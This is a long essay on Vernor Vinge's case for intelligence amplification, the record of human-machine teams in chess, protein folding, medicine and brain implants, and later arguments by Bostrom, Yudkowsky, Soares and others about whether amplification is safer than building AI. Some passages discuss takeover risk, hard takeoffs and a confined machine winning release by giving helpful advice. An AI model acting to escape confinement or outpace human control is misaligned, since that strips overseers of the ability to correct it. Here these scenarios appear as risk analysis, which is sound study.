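At eight bits a letter and six characters a word, 100 bits per second comes to 125 words a minute, which is slower than most people talk. Such a link would give a paralysed person back something like ordinary speech, but it would not make anyone superhuman. The optic nerve offers ten thousand times that rate, but a patient who uses it for a computer loses some sight. Adding a fast channel while keeping the existing senses intact would be far more difficult, which is why Vinge turned to embryos. He expected no success with IA in the first years of such research, but thought it might eventually produce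 animals with extra senses and "interesting intellectual abilities", rather like the hero of his own story.

### Why he could not call it safer

Vinge had hoped that his discussion would produce "clearly safer approaches" to the Singularity. Looking back over his proposals, he was sure only that people should consider them and that they might provide more options.

The one reason Vinge gave for having hoped IA would be safer was that it lets people take part in the change. That is a reason to prefer IA, but it does not make IA safe. Extra options help people only if they can tell when to choose them, and if rivals are as competitive as Vinge believed, each extra route to superhumanity also gives somebody another way to set off the runaway.

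Vinge's first specific worry about IA came from one of his informal reviewers, who pointed out that IA for individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge did not explain how, but his account of the runaway suggests that the first amplified people would be the best at designing further amplifications, so their lead could grow. They would also be free from the start, without having to give helpful advice to get out as a confined machine might. In his 2003 annotated version, Vinge stated the objection as his own and no longer credited the reviewer.

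Vinge also worried about what amplified people would want. He wrote that millions of years of evolution have made humans see competition as deadly. He thought much of this deadliness might be unnecessary in the modern world, where losers adopt the winners' methods and join their enterprises. But an amplified person would still have the old instincts, with far more power to act on them.

This led Vinge to suggest that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one descended from animals with "fang and talon". The suggestion reverses the usual argument for IA, that an amplified mind can be trusted because it began as a human one. But it is weaker than it sounds, because a mind without human hatreds may also lack human affections unless its builders succeed in putting them there. And if builders have a motive to make their machines competitive, as Vinge had said at the symposium,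 the machines will get their rivalry from their makers instead of from evolution. Vinge's comparison identifies different dangers in IA and AI but doesn't settle which is worse.

Sharing amplification with everyone would avoid creating an elite, but Vinge did not find this entirely reassuring. He wrote that even an Internet that wakes up along with all mankind can look like a nightmare, citing Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers*, in which most people on Earth have merged into a single mind. That sentence is missing from the version he annotated, though he still listed the novel as further reading.

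### What would be left of the person

IA appeals to people largely because they expect to still exist afterwards. Vinge doubted this, at least if IA led to strong superhumanity. A mind that lives indefinitely has to keep growing, and he asked what fellow-feeling it could have for its original self once it had grown great enough. He also thought that very fast communication between minds would weaken the boundaries between them, until pieces of a self could be copied and merged.

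Vinge argued this further in the 1998 discussion with Finney and colleagues, where another participant had argued that people who were themselves improving would see the Singularity as a horizon that kept receding. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human might see it that way, but objected that a horizon suggests the same person travelling towards it. He compared the change to an embryo growing into a child. One can say that the embryo has only been enhanced, and the child does include everything the embryo was, but the difference is so large that this description seemed wrong to him. He found it hard to see the process as "'us' just moving along to better things."

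A defender of IA could answer that a child's growing up is nothing to regret. Vinge had some sympathy with this view. In 1993 he wrote that much of what people value, including knowledge, memory and thought, need never be lost. In 1998 he explained that he did not object to becoming something far greater, but that this was not quite what people who wish for immortality have in mind.

In an essay for a 1996 British science fiction convention, which he attached to his 1998 replies to critics, Vinge suggested that losing the separate self might remedy deadly competition. Bacteria compete, but they also exchange genes across a huge range of types, so useful solutions seldom disappear. Companies compete too, and when one fails, its people and their knowledge usually go elsewhere. He imagined a network of superhuman minds that worked in the same way, joining up for a hard problem and splitting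 into smaller minds afterwards. Those that lost a competition would still take part in the network.

Vinge thought that world need not be cruel, but it would undermine the idea of a persistent self, which he called the bedrock of most people's existence. In the essay, his two worries about amplified people are hard to relieve together. People who keep their separate selves probably also keep the fear of death and defeat that makes their rivalry dangerous. If the boundaries between them dissolve, they have less to fight over, but the individuals who wanted to take part in the Singularity may no longer exist.

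### Whether he changed his mind

On 16 September 1998, Vinge gave the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technology, his estimate of what was most likely to happen:

1. A very hard takeoff, or sudden transition, through vast numbers of small computers spread around the world and linked together.
2. No Singularity, because engineers never learn to manage the complexity of software.
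3. IA, tied with "Metaman", a superhuman creature made up of humanity and its technology. The name comes from a 1993 book by Gregory Stock.

Vinge added that betting on any of this was really foolish. He was ranking the outcomes by likelihood, so the list does not show which he thought safest. It also does not contradict his claim that IA is easier than pure AI, which is not among the outcomes he named. He agreed that IA might be slow to develop, but thought it could then become explosive. He also thought it might take people by surprise, because it could come out of research that had not seemed relevant. He expected Metaman to be much gentler.

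Vinge had come to see the speed of the transition as the main influence on its safety. In his replies to critics that year, he wrote that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one but expected a fast one. The 2003 annotations define a hard takeoff as a transition lasting a few hundred hours and a soft takeoff as one lasting decades, perhaps more than a century. The worst case he could imagine was a hard takeoff at the end of an arms race, with two countries squeezing decades of espionage into the last few hours. In *Talk for USENIX'05*, Vinge (2005) added that a soft takeoff might give people time to establish good relations with the new minds.

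Later in 2005, at the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge presented intelligence amplification (IA) as a way to try for a soft takeoff. Thousands of researchers were already working on it, many without thinking about the Singularity. IA might allow them to keep up as events approached the runaway, and with the Internet it might let very large numbers of thoughtful people give advice. Vinge admitted this might not slow the transition, but he hoped it would allow some consideration and control.

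In the same talk he passed on an objection from his friend Mike Gannis, who feared IA because of the "bloody baggage" that humans carry. Gannis said that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only one person to go first, and he patted himself on the chest. Vinge agreed with everything except the choice of Gannis. To reduce the danger, he proposed that governments and others should encourage public research, since nobody could ban secret military work on IA, and that as many people as possible should benefit from it. He argued that humanity as a whole is already a source of more-than-human wisdom.

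Both measures deal mainly with the elite, by making it harder for a small group to get far ahead. They would not change anybody's instincts, and wide access would also strengthen people who wanted to do harm. Vinge was relying on the rest of the population to restrain the small group, which is most plausible if amplification comes slowly enough for most people to get it in time.

In *Non-Singularity scenarios*, a summary of a talk Vinge gave in 2007, Brand reports that Vinge again expected AI to bring about the Singularity, with machines passing human abilities with shocking suddenness. But in a 2008 interview, *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge told Orban that if the transition took years, IA or medicine would probably have enhanced people's intelligence by then. In his 2005 talk, IA was supposed to help bring about a soft takeoff, whereas in the interview people need a slow transition to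 benefit from IA. IA and a slow transition can support each other, but IA offers little protection if something else starts a fast transition first.

His most direct statement about safety comes from notes for a talk at a conference on applications of AI. Vinge (2010) wrote that many enthusiasts see IA as a safe and comforting path, because people who are becoming smarter themselves might find the Singularity as easy to navigate as earlier technological revolutions. He did not think extreme IA would be especially safe if it came abruptly, since humans are "naturally bloody-minded", but it could also come gradually. He paraphrased the writer David Brin's idea that the computer would provide processing power while the human part provided desires and goals. If Vinge was right about human nature, this arrangement would still be dangerous, because the desires and goals would be human.

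He sounded warmer about IA in an interview with Marshall in *time will tell*, given after he published *The Children of the Sky* (2011). He said that humans had a lot of potential for moral improvement, and that both IA and the Internet looked very attractive to him. He saw their great virtue as giving people a way to guide the transition and make sure that physical humans and humanlike minds survived. He also said that his overall opinion had not changed very much over the years, which is fair, because even here he did not call IA clearly safer than AI, although he was readier to trust the people who would use it. He still thought that nonliving materials probably allowed much faster and larger minds, so amplified people might guide the transition without being able to keep up with what followed.

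## How have the amplification projects Vinge proposed turned out?

By the time Vinge gave that interview, chess players had been trying out his 1993 proposal for human-computer teams for more than a decade. No other project on his list has such a full record, because tournaments score people, machines and teams on the same scale.

### Chess teams

In 1998, a year after losing a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, tried playing with a computer's help. He and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which each consulted a program during the games. Kasparov called the format Advanced Chess, and in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) described the aim as "a synthesis of the best of man and machine". The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier without computers. Because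 the programs checked both men's calculations, Kasparov's skill at calculating no longer gave him much of an advantage.

The "freestyle" tournaments that began online in 2005 admitted people, programs and mixed teams, which players called centaurs. In Kasparov's account of the first one, quoted in the blog post *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*, the chess supercomputer Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two American amateurs with three computers, Steven Cramton (rated 1685) and Zackary Stephen (rated 1398), won the tournament, beating teams of strong grandmasters. By the usual formula, a player rated 1685 can expect to score about one point in a hundred games against an unaided grandmaster rated 2500.

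Kasparov concluded that a weak chess player with a machine and a good way of working with it could beat a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong player who worked less well with a machine. *Effective Generative AI* (2024), a paper in favour of human-algorithm teams, quotes this as support for using such teams well beyond chess.

Organisers held eight of these tournaments up to 2008. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024), a centaur consistently took first place, even though the best programs were already stronger than any human. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used Stockfish 4, a stronger program from 2013, to judge the moves in 850 freestyle performances and about as many by programs playing alone in the same years. Of the hundred performances that agreed most often with Stockfish's choices, 85 came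 from freestyle events. But the freestyle players made slightly larger mistakes on average than the programs. That difference came from one series of matches between programs, played at a slower pace than the freestyle games, so extra thinking time may explain it.

The centaurs' advantage had become small by 2014. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) gives interim results from a thirty-participant tournament that Nickel was directing. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs led programs playing alone by 53.5 points to 42.5, with 24 wins, 13 losses and 59 draws. If the two sides were equally strong, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. The centaurs had also played White, which moves first, more often than Black, and 20 of their 24 wins came with White. With equal numbers of games as White and Black, their share of the points would fall from 55.7% to about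 54.4%. Against one private program on unusually powerful hardware, centaurs scored only half the points over thirty games.

Nickel also reported that the people picked openings, decided which lines deserved deeper analysis, and compared programs that disagreed. They also lost time, made operating errors and misread positions. In one game, a centaur playing Black trusted several programs that rated the position as a draw, and he exchanged pieces into an even endgame. He missed a winning attack that his opponent's program found while he was thinking. In later tests, one popular program took about three minutes to find the attack, and another took eighty minutes to show even a slight preference for it. The player could have won if he had sensed that the position was worth more time.

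### Whether a person still adds anything

The programs improved again when developers added neural networks. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the rules allow programs. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, described games from a few years earlier that he had won by finding moves the programs missed. In one, the programs recommended a line that won a pawn but led to a drawn endgame, while he saw that a different move led to a winning one. In the championship, two more wins than losses were enough for the title, and one win came from a clerical error. In another game he spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make his opponent advance a pawn. He then had to give up the plan because the next step would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, which allows a draw under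 the rules.

In the following final, which ran from 2022 to 2025, nobody won a game by outplaying an opponent. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, counted 126 draws and ten wins, all ten resulting from the sudden death of one player. Ten people shared the title. The organisers could find only fifteen qualified players willing to take part in the next final, instead of seventeen.

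The people may still have contributed something. Most strong players believe that perfect chess ends in a draw. If so, two nearly perfect teams will draw almost every game, and a small human contribution will not show in the results. Krakowski and colleagues (2023) studied 112 players who competed in conventional, centaur and engine tournaments between 2000 and 2017. Draws made up 39% of the conventional games, 54% of the centaur games and 77% of the engine games.

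Even in the engine games, people chose and adjusted the programs. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, cites Krakowski and colleagues' finding that once strong programs were involved, ordinary chess skill predicted results less well and skill in selecting and configuring the programs mattered more. Software has since taken over some of that work. *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) reports that when engines give conflicting advice, a program now chooses between them.

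Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated this kind of choice. They paired Maia, a program that imitates human players rated about 1900, with Leela, which had learned only by playing against itself. Whenever the two disagreed about a move, a "manager" picked one of their suggestions. The pair played a thousand games against Stockfish, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

| Who chose the moves | Average score per game |
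|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Random choice between them | Between 0.35 and 0.40 |
| Strong chess program as manager | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Manager trained only on which partner did better | 0.54 |
| "Oracle" that could simulate the opponent's replies | 0.80 |

The trained manager did better than the chess expert, which supports Kasparov's point that a good method can matter more than chess skill. But the strongest expert would have scored 0.94 playing without either partner. As the researchers paired Maia with stronger versions of Leela, the trained manager's gain shrank and then disappeared. The oracle still produced gains, which Shoresh and Loewenstein took as a sign of untapped potential. However, the oracle simulated the opponent exactly, which a real player cannot do, and such foresight might help any pair of programs, so the result does not show that the humanlike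 partner contributed anything special.

### Human intuition and machine search

Foldit, an online game that researchers at the University of Washington released in 2008, closely matches Vinge's proposal that people should guide hill-climbing programs. A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into the shape with the lowest energy. The program Rosetta searched for that shape, but often stopped at a higher-energy one that no small change could improve. In Foldit, players see the protein in three dimensions and pull and twist parts of it, while the computer refines the details. Players score more points for lower energy.

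Cooper and colleagues (2010), in *Predicting protein structures with a multiplayer online game*, tested players on ten proteins whose structures had not been published. The best players did better than Rosetta on five, about as well on three and worse on two. They were willing to make a structure temporarily worse to reach a better one, which a simple hill-climbing program cannot do. In 2011, players produced a model of a monkey virus protein within three weeks that was accurate enough for scientists to work out the structure after more than ten years of failure.

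Players could also save their methods as small programs and share them. The most popular one resembled a procedure that Rosetta's developers had worked out separately. Some of what looked like human intuition was therefore a technique that a machine could carry out once someone had written it down.

In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicted most proteins in an international blind test about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. It had learned from structures that scientists had spent decades determining, but it needed no person to guide its search. That removed most of the need for Foldit's original puzzles. By then, Foldit's players were also designing new proteins, and in a 2019 study, laboratory tests confirmed that 56 of their 146 designs folded into stable proteins. The game later let players use AlphaFold to check their designs.

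### Decision support

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* separates two easily confused measures for most uses outside games. Let *P(H)* be a person's performance, *P(A)* the machine's and *P(H+A)* the team's.

*augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)*

*synergy = P(H+A) − the larger of P(H) and P(A)*

A team can therefore do better than the person and still do worse than the machine. Two experiments with different outcomes appear in a large review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*:

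| Task | Person | AI | Team | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The review covers 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, with 370 comparisons. To combine them, Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each difference in standard deviations. On average, human-AI teams beat people working alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better, the person or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Teams did 0.46 better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This pattern makes sense if the person has the last word, because someone who is worse than the AI at a task will often also be worse at judging when to overrule it.

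Teams lost 0.27 on decision-making tasks and gained 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images. However, only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creation tasks, and the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The average is weaker evidence about Vinge's proposal than it seems. In most of the experiments, the AI gave advice and a person decided whether to take it, which is the "oracular" decision support Vinge wanted to replace. Only three gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Researchers had hardly tested how people and AI work together, which Kasparov had said made the difference.

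Later studies of medicine mostly fit the same pattern. In a 2024 trial with fifty doctors, those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. A 2025 trial by some of the same researchers tested decisions about treatment. Doctors with GPT-4 clearly outscored doctors without it, but did about as well as GPT-4 alone. Bean and colleagues (2025) tested about 1,300 members of the public on written medical scenarios. When the researchers gave language models the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever source they liked. The weak part was the conversation between person and machine, because participants often left out important details or did not follow correct suggestions.

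A Swedish breast-cancer screening trial with more than 100,000 women tested a fixed division of labour between AI and radiologists. An AI sorted the X-rays by risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the others. In results from 2025, this method found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings than having two radiologists read every image. Follow-up results in 2026 showed no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings. The trial demonstrates augmentation, because the combination did better than radiologists alone. But no group had the AI decide alone, so the trial can't show synergy, which would require the combination to beat the AI as well. Other studies often have the same gap. Of the 84 recent chess studies in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, only seven measured synergy, and none of those seven tested a language model.

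### Links to the brain

Vinge's 100-bit-per-second link for stroke patients would carry words out of the brain, while his million-bit-per-second link through the optic nerve would carry data into it.

Researchers usually measure cursor control by asking a patient to select squares on a grid. With *N* squares, the rate in bits per second is

*log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) / seconds*

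The best participant in a 2017 study by the BrainGate group achieved roughly four bits per second. That rate is equivalent to making forty selections a minute without a mistake on a grid of 65 squares, where each correct selection is worth six bits. In 2024 Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, reported 8 bits per second for its first patient, compared with about 10 for its engineers using an ordinary mouse.

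Speech implants record from the brain areas that control the mouth and throat, and a program turns the signals into words. Their developers report speed in words per minute, and the equivalent in bits depends on whether one counts the bits used to store the text or the new information it carries. Computers commonly store a letter in eight bits, but the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that each letter of English adds only about one bit of new information because the language is highly predictable.

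| Speech | Words per minute | Bits per second at 8 per letter | Bits per second at 1 per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implant with a 125,000-word vocabulary (2023) | 62 | 50 | 6 |
| Implant with a 1,024-word vocabulary (2023) | 78 | 62 | 8 |
| Implant in regular home use (2025) | 56 | 45 | 6 |
| Ordinary conversation | About 150 | 120 | 15 |

By the more generous count, the implants have reached about half of Vinge's 100 bits per second or more. By Shannon's count they are far below it, as is ordinary speech. The woman who reached 78 words a minute had lost her speech to a stroke, and her previous device managed about 14, so she gained what Vinge had hoped for. In both 2023 studies, about a quarter of the words were wrong. For the man who used his implant at home, up to 99% of words were correct in tests. All three systems used a language model to guess likely words, so some of the information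 in the text came from the computer rather than the patient's brain.

The hardware may be capable of higher rates. In 2025 the company Paradromics reported more than 200 bits per second from implants in sheep, measured by how well a computer could identify the sounds the animals were hearing. This shows that the device can record information at that rate, but not that a person could choose words that quickly.

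Progress in the other direction is much further from Vinge's figure. PRIMA, a chip that surgeons place under the retina, restored some central vision to most of the patients who completed a trial published in 2025. It has 378 light-sensitive pixels and stimulates the eye about thirty times a second. If every pulse from every pixel carried one bit, that would be about 11,000 bits per second, or 1% of what Vinge imagined, and the amount that reaches the brain is surely lower. The chip also works through surviving cells in the eye rather than connecting directly to the optic nerve.

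These devices restore part of an ability the patient has lost. A healthy person with a keyboard and screen still exchanges information with a computer faster than any of the patients do.

### Do machines outgrow their partners?

In chess and in protein prediction, teams of people and machines did better than machines alone for some years, until the machines no longer needed human help. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* offers an explanation for decisions about single moves. As a machine gets further ahead of a person, the person has fewer chances to improve its choices but just as many to make them worse.

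People can avoid such a decline by accepting all the machine's suggestions when they know it is better. The team then performs as well as the machine, except for delays and slips, but this is no longer amplification because the person adds nothing. The correspondence players may have reached that point. The average loss in Vaccaro and colleagues' review therefore partly reflects people who trusted themselves too much, which training might correct.

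Some teams did better than either partner alone. *Effective Generative AI* cites a 2022 study by Orfanoudaki and colleagues in which combining expert intuition with an algorithm outperformed both the best experts and the best algorithm. The bird photographs are another example. A person can also learn from a machine and then work without it. The chess survey describes an experiment in which four elite grandmasters solved positions better after studying ideas extracted from the program AlphaZero. But the elite debaters who practised against a persuasive AI in 2026 showed no significant improvement.

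In the comments on *Gwern about centaurs*, a forum post by avturchin, one reader objected that results from games with limited options and complete information don't generalise so easily to everything people do. Gwern Branwen replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had made the same generalisation when it favoured the centaurs. This is a fair complaint about them, but it doesn't answer the objection. A chess program has complete information about the board. In other work, a person may have information the machine lacks and can contribute it however capable the machine becomes, but only until the machine can get that information too.

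Whether Vinge was right that amplification is the easier route to superhuman intelligence depends largely on what counts as superhuman. If it means doing better than any unaided person, he was right, though the achievement is modest. A champion with a useful program can outperform the champion alone long before the program could do so without help.

However, Vinge wanted amplification to lead to minds that keep improving, and the record on that is less favourable. In chess and protein folding, nearly all the later progress came from the machines, while people's abilities stayed much the same. Vinge expected amplification to be easier because humans already contain solutions to the hardest problems. AlphaFold and the chess engines did not need to reproduce those solutions, although AlphaFold depended on data that people had collected. To keep up, the human partner would need to improve too,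 or at least exchange information with the machine much faster. Without biological changes to the brain, that would require the kind of direct link whose measured rates still fall furthest short of what Vinge hoped.

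## Is amplifying human intelligence a safer path than building AI?

Vinge thought amplification was probably easier than pure AI, but he could not say it was safer. Later writers made a more definite case for its safety, and some of the people who fear AI most have come to favour amplification.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave the basic reason amplification might be safer. Bostrom called it "augmentation" and treated it as a way of shaping what a powerful mind wants. Developers would take a mind that already has acceptable values, such as a decent person's, and make it more intelligent. They would not have to define harm or kindness in code, because the mind would already understand both about as well as anyone does. Bostrom expected augmentation to look more attractive as people lost hope in the alternatives. But he warned that human motives are complicated and poorly understood,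 and might not remain stable if the mind became vastly more intelligent.

Biological amplification would also be gradual. Doctors could see how the first amplified people turned out before attempting larger changes, and everyone else would have time to get used to them or be amplified themselves. But developers can copy an AI thousands of times within hours, which leaves little time to notice a mistake.

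### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky used to argue against waiting for amplification. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared it to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, and argued that anyone who understood flight well enough to do that could more easily build the aircraft. He also argued that evolution did not design the brain for people to modify, and that a change in its chemical balance can bring on schizophrenia. He thought an enhanced mind would be more likely to go insane the further it went beyond the normal human range, and that an insane genius might build a dangerous AI. He considered smaller improvements hardly worth the effort, since one could instead find an extremely able person already alive and have them work on the problem.

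He was not confident that AI was easier or safer than amplification, and said he might change jobs if a good enough amplification technique appeared. He worried mainly that AI would come first. He did not think the world could wait, because halting a technology tends to require everyone's agreement, which he considered impossible to get.

Yudkowsky now thinks the world has to halt AI anyway. In a passage that *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes, he guessed that ordinary researchers with a hundred years to work would settle on a plausible but wrong solution and kill everyone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares call for people to stop developing more powerful AI, and they consider human enhancement the most promising use of the extra time.

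Yudkowsky and Soares give their reasons in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website. They think the alignment problem, which is to make a superhuman AI want what people want, is solvable in principle, but that today's researchers cannot reliably tell whether they have solved it. Alchemists were in the same position when they felt sure they were about to make gold. People usually learn from such failures, but the first failure with a superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that researchers "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or John von Neumann would catch their own rationalisations and expect a plan to work only when it would. Such people would also be "pre-aligned", with the same basic motives as everyone else.

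In this plan, the amplified people build a superintelligence. Vinge presented amplification as a different route to superhuman minds, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want it as preparation for AI, so they are comparing AI that ordinary researchers build soon with AI that better researchers build later. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, an appeal to biologists and investors, they add that smarter people might design better treaties and institutions, which would be useful even if those people never solved alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have talked to biotechnology researchers who see promising approaches, but are very uncertain whether the plan would work.

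### Merging with AI

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil wants people to merge with AI as it develops, rather than halt it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that people would connect their brains to increasingly powerful computers until most of their thinking was nonbiological. He expected AI to reflect human values because it would be embedded in human bodies and brains, so there would be no separate machine species to fear. Elon Musk has given a similar reason for founding Neuralink. He argued that even friendly AI would leave people behind, and that the slow connection between brains and computers, mostly through typing, keeps people separate from AI. He said a fast enough implant would let them merge with it and keep up.

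Yudkowsky and Soares think enhancing humans is hopeless as a way to keep pace with AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they compare it to building cyborg horses in 1908 to compete with the Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible, but nobody would manage to build one before the car. Looking at a screen already works very well for getting data into the brain. An implant would have to do the harder job of loading knowledge in a form that fits a person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists do not know what that form is.

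Even a perfect implant would not establish Kurzweil's conclusion about values. If the machine does most of the thinking, the combination is safe only if the machine is trustworthy, and connecting it to a brain does not make it trustworthy. The human part might still choose the goals, but it would base its choices on information from the machine. Merging therefore requires solving the alignment problem, just as building a separate AI does, and solving it quickly, because supporters of merging do not propose to stop AI in the meantime.

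### Whether human values would last

A commenter on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, a survey by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, objected that amplification has the same central difficulty as AI, which is that nobody knows how to make a mind much more intelligent while keeping its preferences the same. Starting with a human mind helps only if the person's values stay intact as their intelligence increases.

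Yudkowsky and Soares answer by proposing only a limited increase in intelligence. Their researchers would have essentially the same brains and emotions as other people, and would not have to stay sane while growing into minds millions of times larger. This answer is reasonable if the increase is no larger than the differences that already exist between people, since very intelligent people do not seem fundamentally different from others in their morals. But the case for safety weakens as the amplified person becomes more superhuman, so it gives no support to amplification as a route to what Vinge called strong superhumanity.

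Even a modest increase in intelligence may have side effects. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview* discusses "Algernon's law", named after Daniel Keyes's story about a man and a mouse whose new intelligence does not last. The law holds that if evolution could easily have made people more intelligent but did not, the change probably had some disadvantage. The law has exceptions. Evolution selected for surviving descendants, so a change it selected against might only make people have fewer children, or need more food, which is no longer scarce in rich countries. Breeders or engineers can also apply stronger selection than nature did. The law is still a reason to watch for unintended changes in character, particularly if doctors select for test scores because kindness is harder to measure.

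Brain emulation, or uploading, would avoid the limits of biology but put far more strain on human values. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book, lists three supposed advantages over AI and his doubts about each:

- People understand how human minds perform, but they know much less about how a modified emulation would behave.
- An emulation would inherit human values, but only if the copy was good enough. A cruder copy might do useful work without them, and humans are often not very nice in any case.
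- The transition might be slower, though it is not clear why.

The second doubt is a particular problem for a commercial product, because a company could sell an emulation as soon as it was a competent engineer, whether or not it had kept the original person's conscience.

Research on emulation might also help people build AI modelled on the brain before anyone completes a good emulation. If emulations came first, they might later build AI, and the world would face a second dangerous transition. Bostrom thought this second transition would probably be less explosive, because the emulations would already be numerous and fast. Yudkowsky doubted in 2008 that emulations could come first, since a technology able to scan a brain in enough detail to emulate it would probably bring more than enough computing power and knowledge to build an AI.

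### Who would get it

One of Vinge's reviewers feared that amplification would create a sinister elite. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen answers this fear much as Vinge did in 2005, arguing that if amplification is widely available, the majority also becomes better at restraining those who do harm.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose slowly enhancing a small group of researchers, starting with visibly altruistic people and putting them in a well-designed institution. They think people have some chance of telling who is really kind. They accept that a power grab is a reasonable worry, but consider it much easier to manage than a superintelligence with incomprehensible motives.

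These two replies are hard to combine, because wide access gives up the chance to select for kindness, while selection creates an elite, however good its members. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen assumes that access would be open, because he considers restricting it largely impractical and ethically fraught. Selection also depends on the method of amplification, since an institution can examine the character of an adult volunteer but not of an embryo. If amplification begins before birth, the institution can still choose among the adults twenty-five years later, but the ones it rejects will be just as intelligent and free to work elsewhere.

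### Would smarter people build dangerous AI sooner?

AI research needs researchers, and many very intelligent people already choose the field. Benson-Tilsen, who works on intelligence amplification, has set out the case that it would make matters worse, although he does not believe every reason he lists.

He distinguishes "Red" research, which applies ideas that already work on an enormous scale, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas. Cleverer people would help Blue research more, because it needs difficult thoughts, while Red research needs chips, electricity and money. Blue research is also harder to regulate, because it needs no large data centre that inspectors could find. Regulation would speed up less than either kind of research, because officials need time to understand the danger and negotiate, and most of them would have been born before amplification was available. Regulators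 might then be unable to control the researchers.

Amplification would also make safety researchers smarter, so the outcome depends on whether they or the people building AI gain more. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) left this open. Smarter humans might be wiser about AI, but more people can work in parallel on building AI than on making it safe, so a general increase in ability might help the builders more.

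Benson-Tilsen argues the opposite in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. He says extra intelligence should help safety more, because people trying to build a powerful AI can fail repeatedly and learn from each attempt, while those trying to make the first superhuman AI safe must get it right before trying it, using only theory. This is a good argument against treating the two kinds of work alike, but it has to be weighed against his own point that Blue research also lacks ideas more than anything else. Nobody has measured which kind of work would gain more from another thousand people of exceptional ability.

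His other replies concern motive. If millions of gifted scientists were already curing diseases, people would have less reason to take risks with AI to find cures. Cleverer AI researchers would also see the danger more vividly, and the less clever ones would find it harder to ignore warnings from obviously more able people. But so far, recognizing the danger has not been enough to stop leading AI companies. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction, and all three companies went on building it.

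Benson-Tilsen also uses the "reversal test", which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed for objections to enhancement. Anyone who thinks that more intelligence would be harmful should say whether less would be better. If less would not be better, they must believe that people already have exactly the right amount, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Benson-Tilsen takes it as obvious that making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger. This is plausible for most dangers, but a critic can disagree about AI, because people who were not intelligent enough to build a superhuman machine would be safe from it. The critic can also object to the change in intelligence rather than the level, arguing that a sudden supply of talent would leave less time for slower work such as diplomacy.

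### How much embryo selection could add

Most of this debate assumes a large increase in intelligence. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman, a former MIRI researcher, and Bostrom estimated how much parents could raise their children's intelligence by choosing among embryos from in vitro fertilisation. They concluded that the effects over fifty years might be significant but were unlikely to be drastic.

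The calculation is simple. A couple's embryos differ in their genes, and so in the IQ that a genetic test would predict for them. If *σ* is the standard deviation of those predictions, and *k* is the number of standard deviations by which the best of *n* embryos is expected to exceed the average, then

*expected gain = k × σ*

For ten embryos, *k* is about 1.54. Shulman and Bostrom set *σ* at 7.5 IQ points and simulated ten million couples, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that reproduces their results. Selecting the best of ten embryos gained 11.5 points over choosing one at random. Each additional embryo adds less, so selecting the best of a hundred would gain only about 18.8 points.

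The value of *σ* depends on how well the test predicts intelligence. About half of the relevant genetic variation in a population occurs between siblings, and IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so if the test can explain a share *s* of the differences in IQ,

*σ = 15 × √(s/2)*

| Share of differences explained | σ (IQ points) | Expected gain, best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| 33% | 6.1 | 9.4 |
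| 10% | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| 5% | 2.4 | 3.6 |

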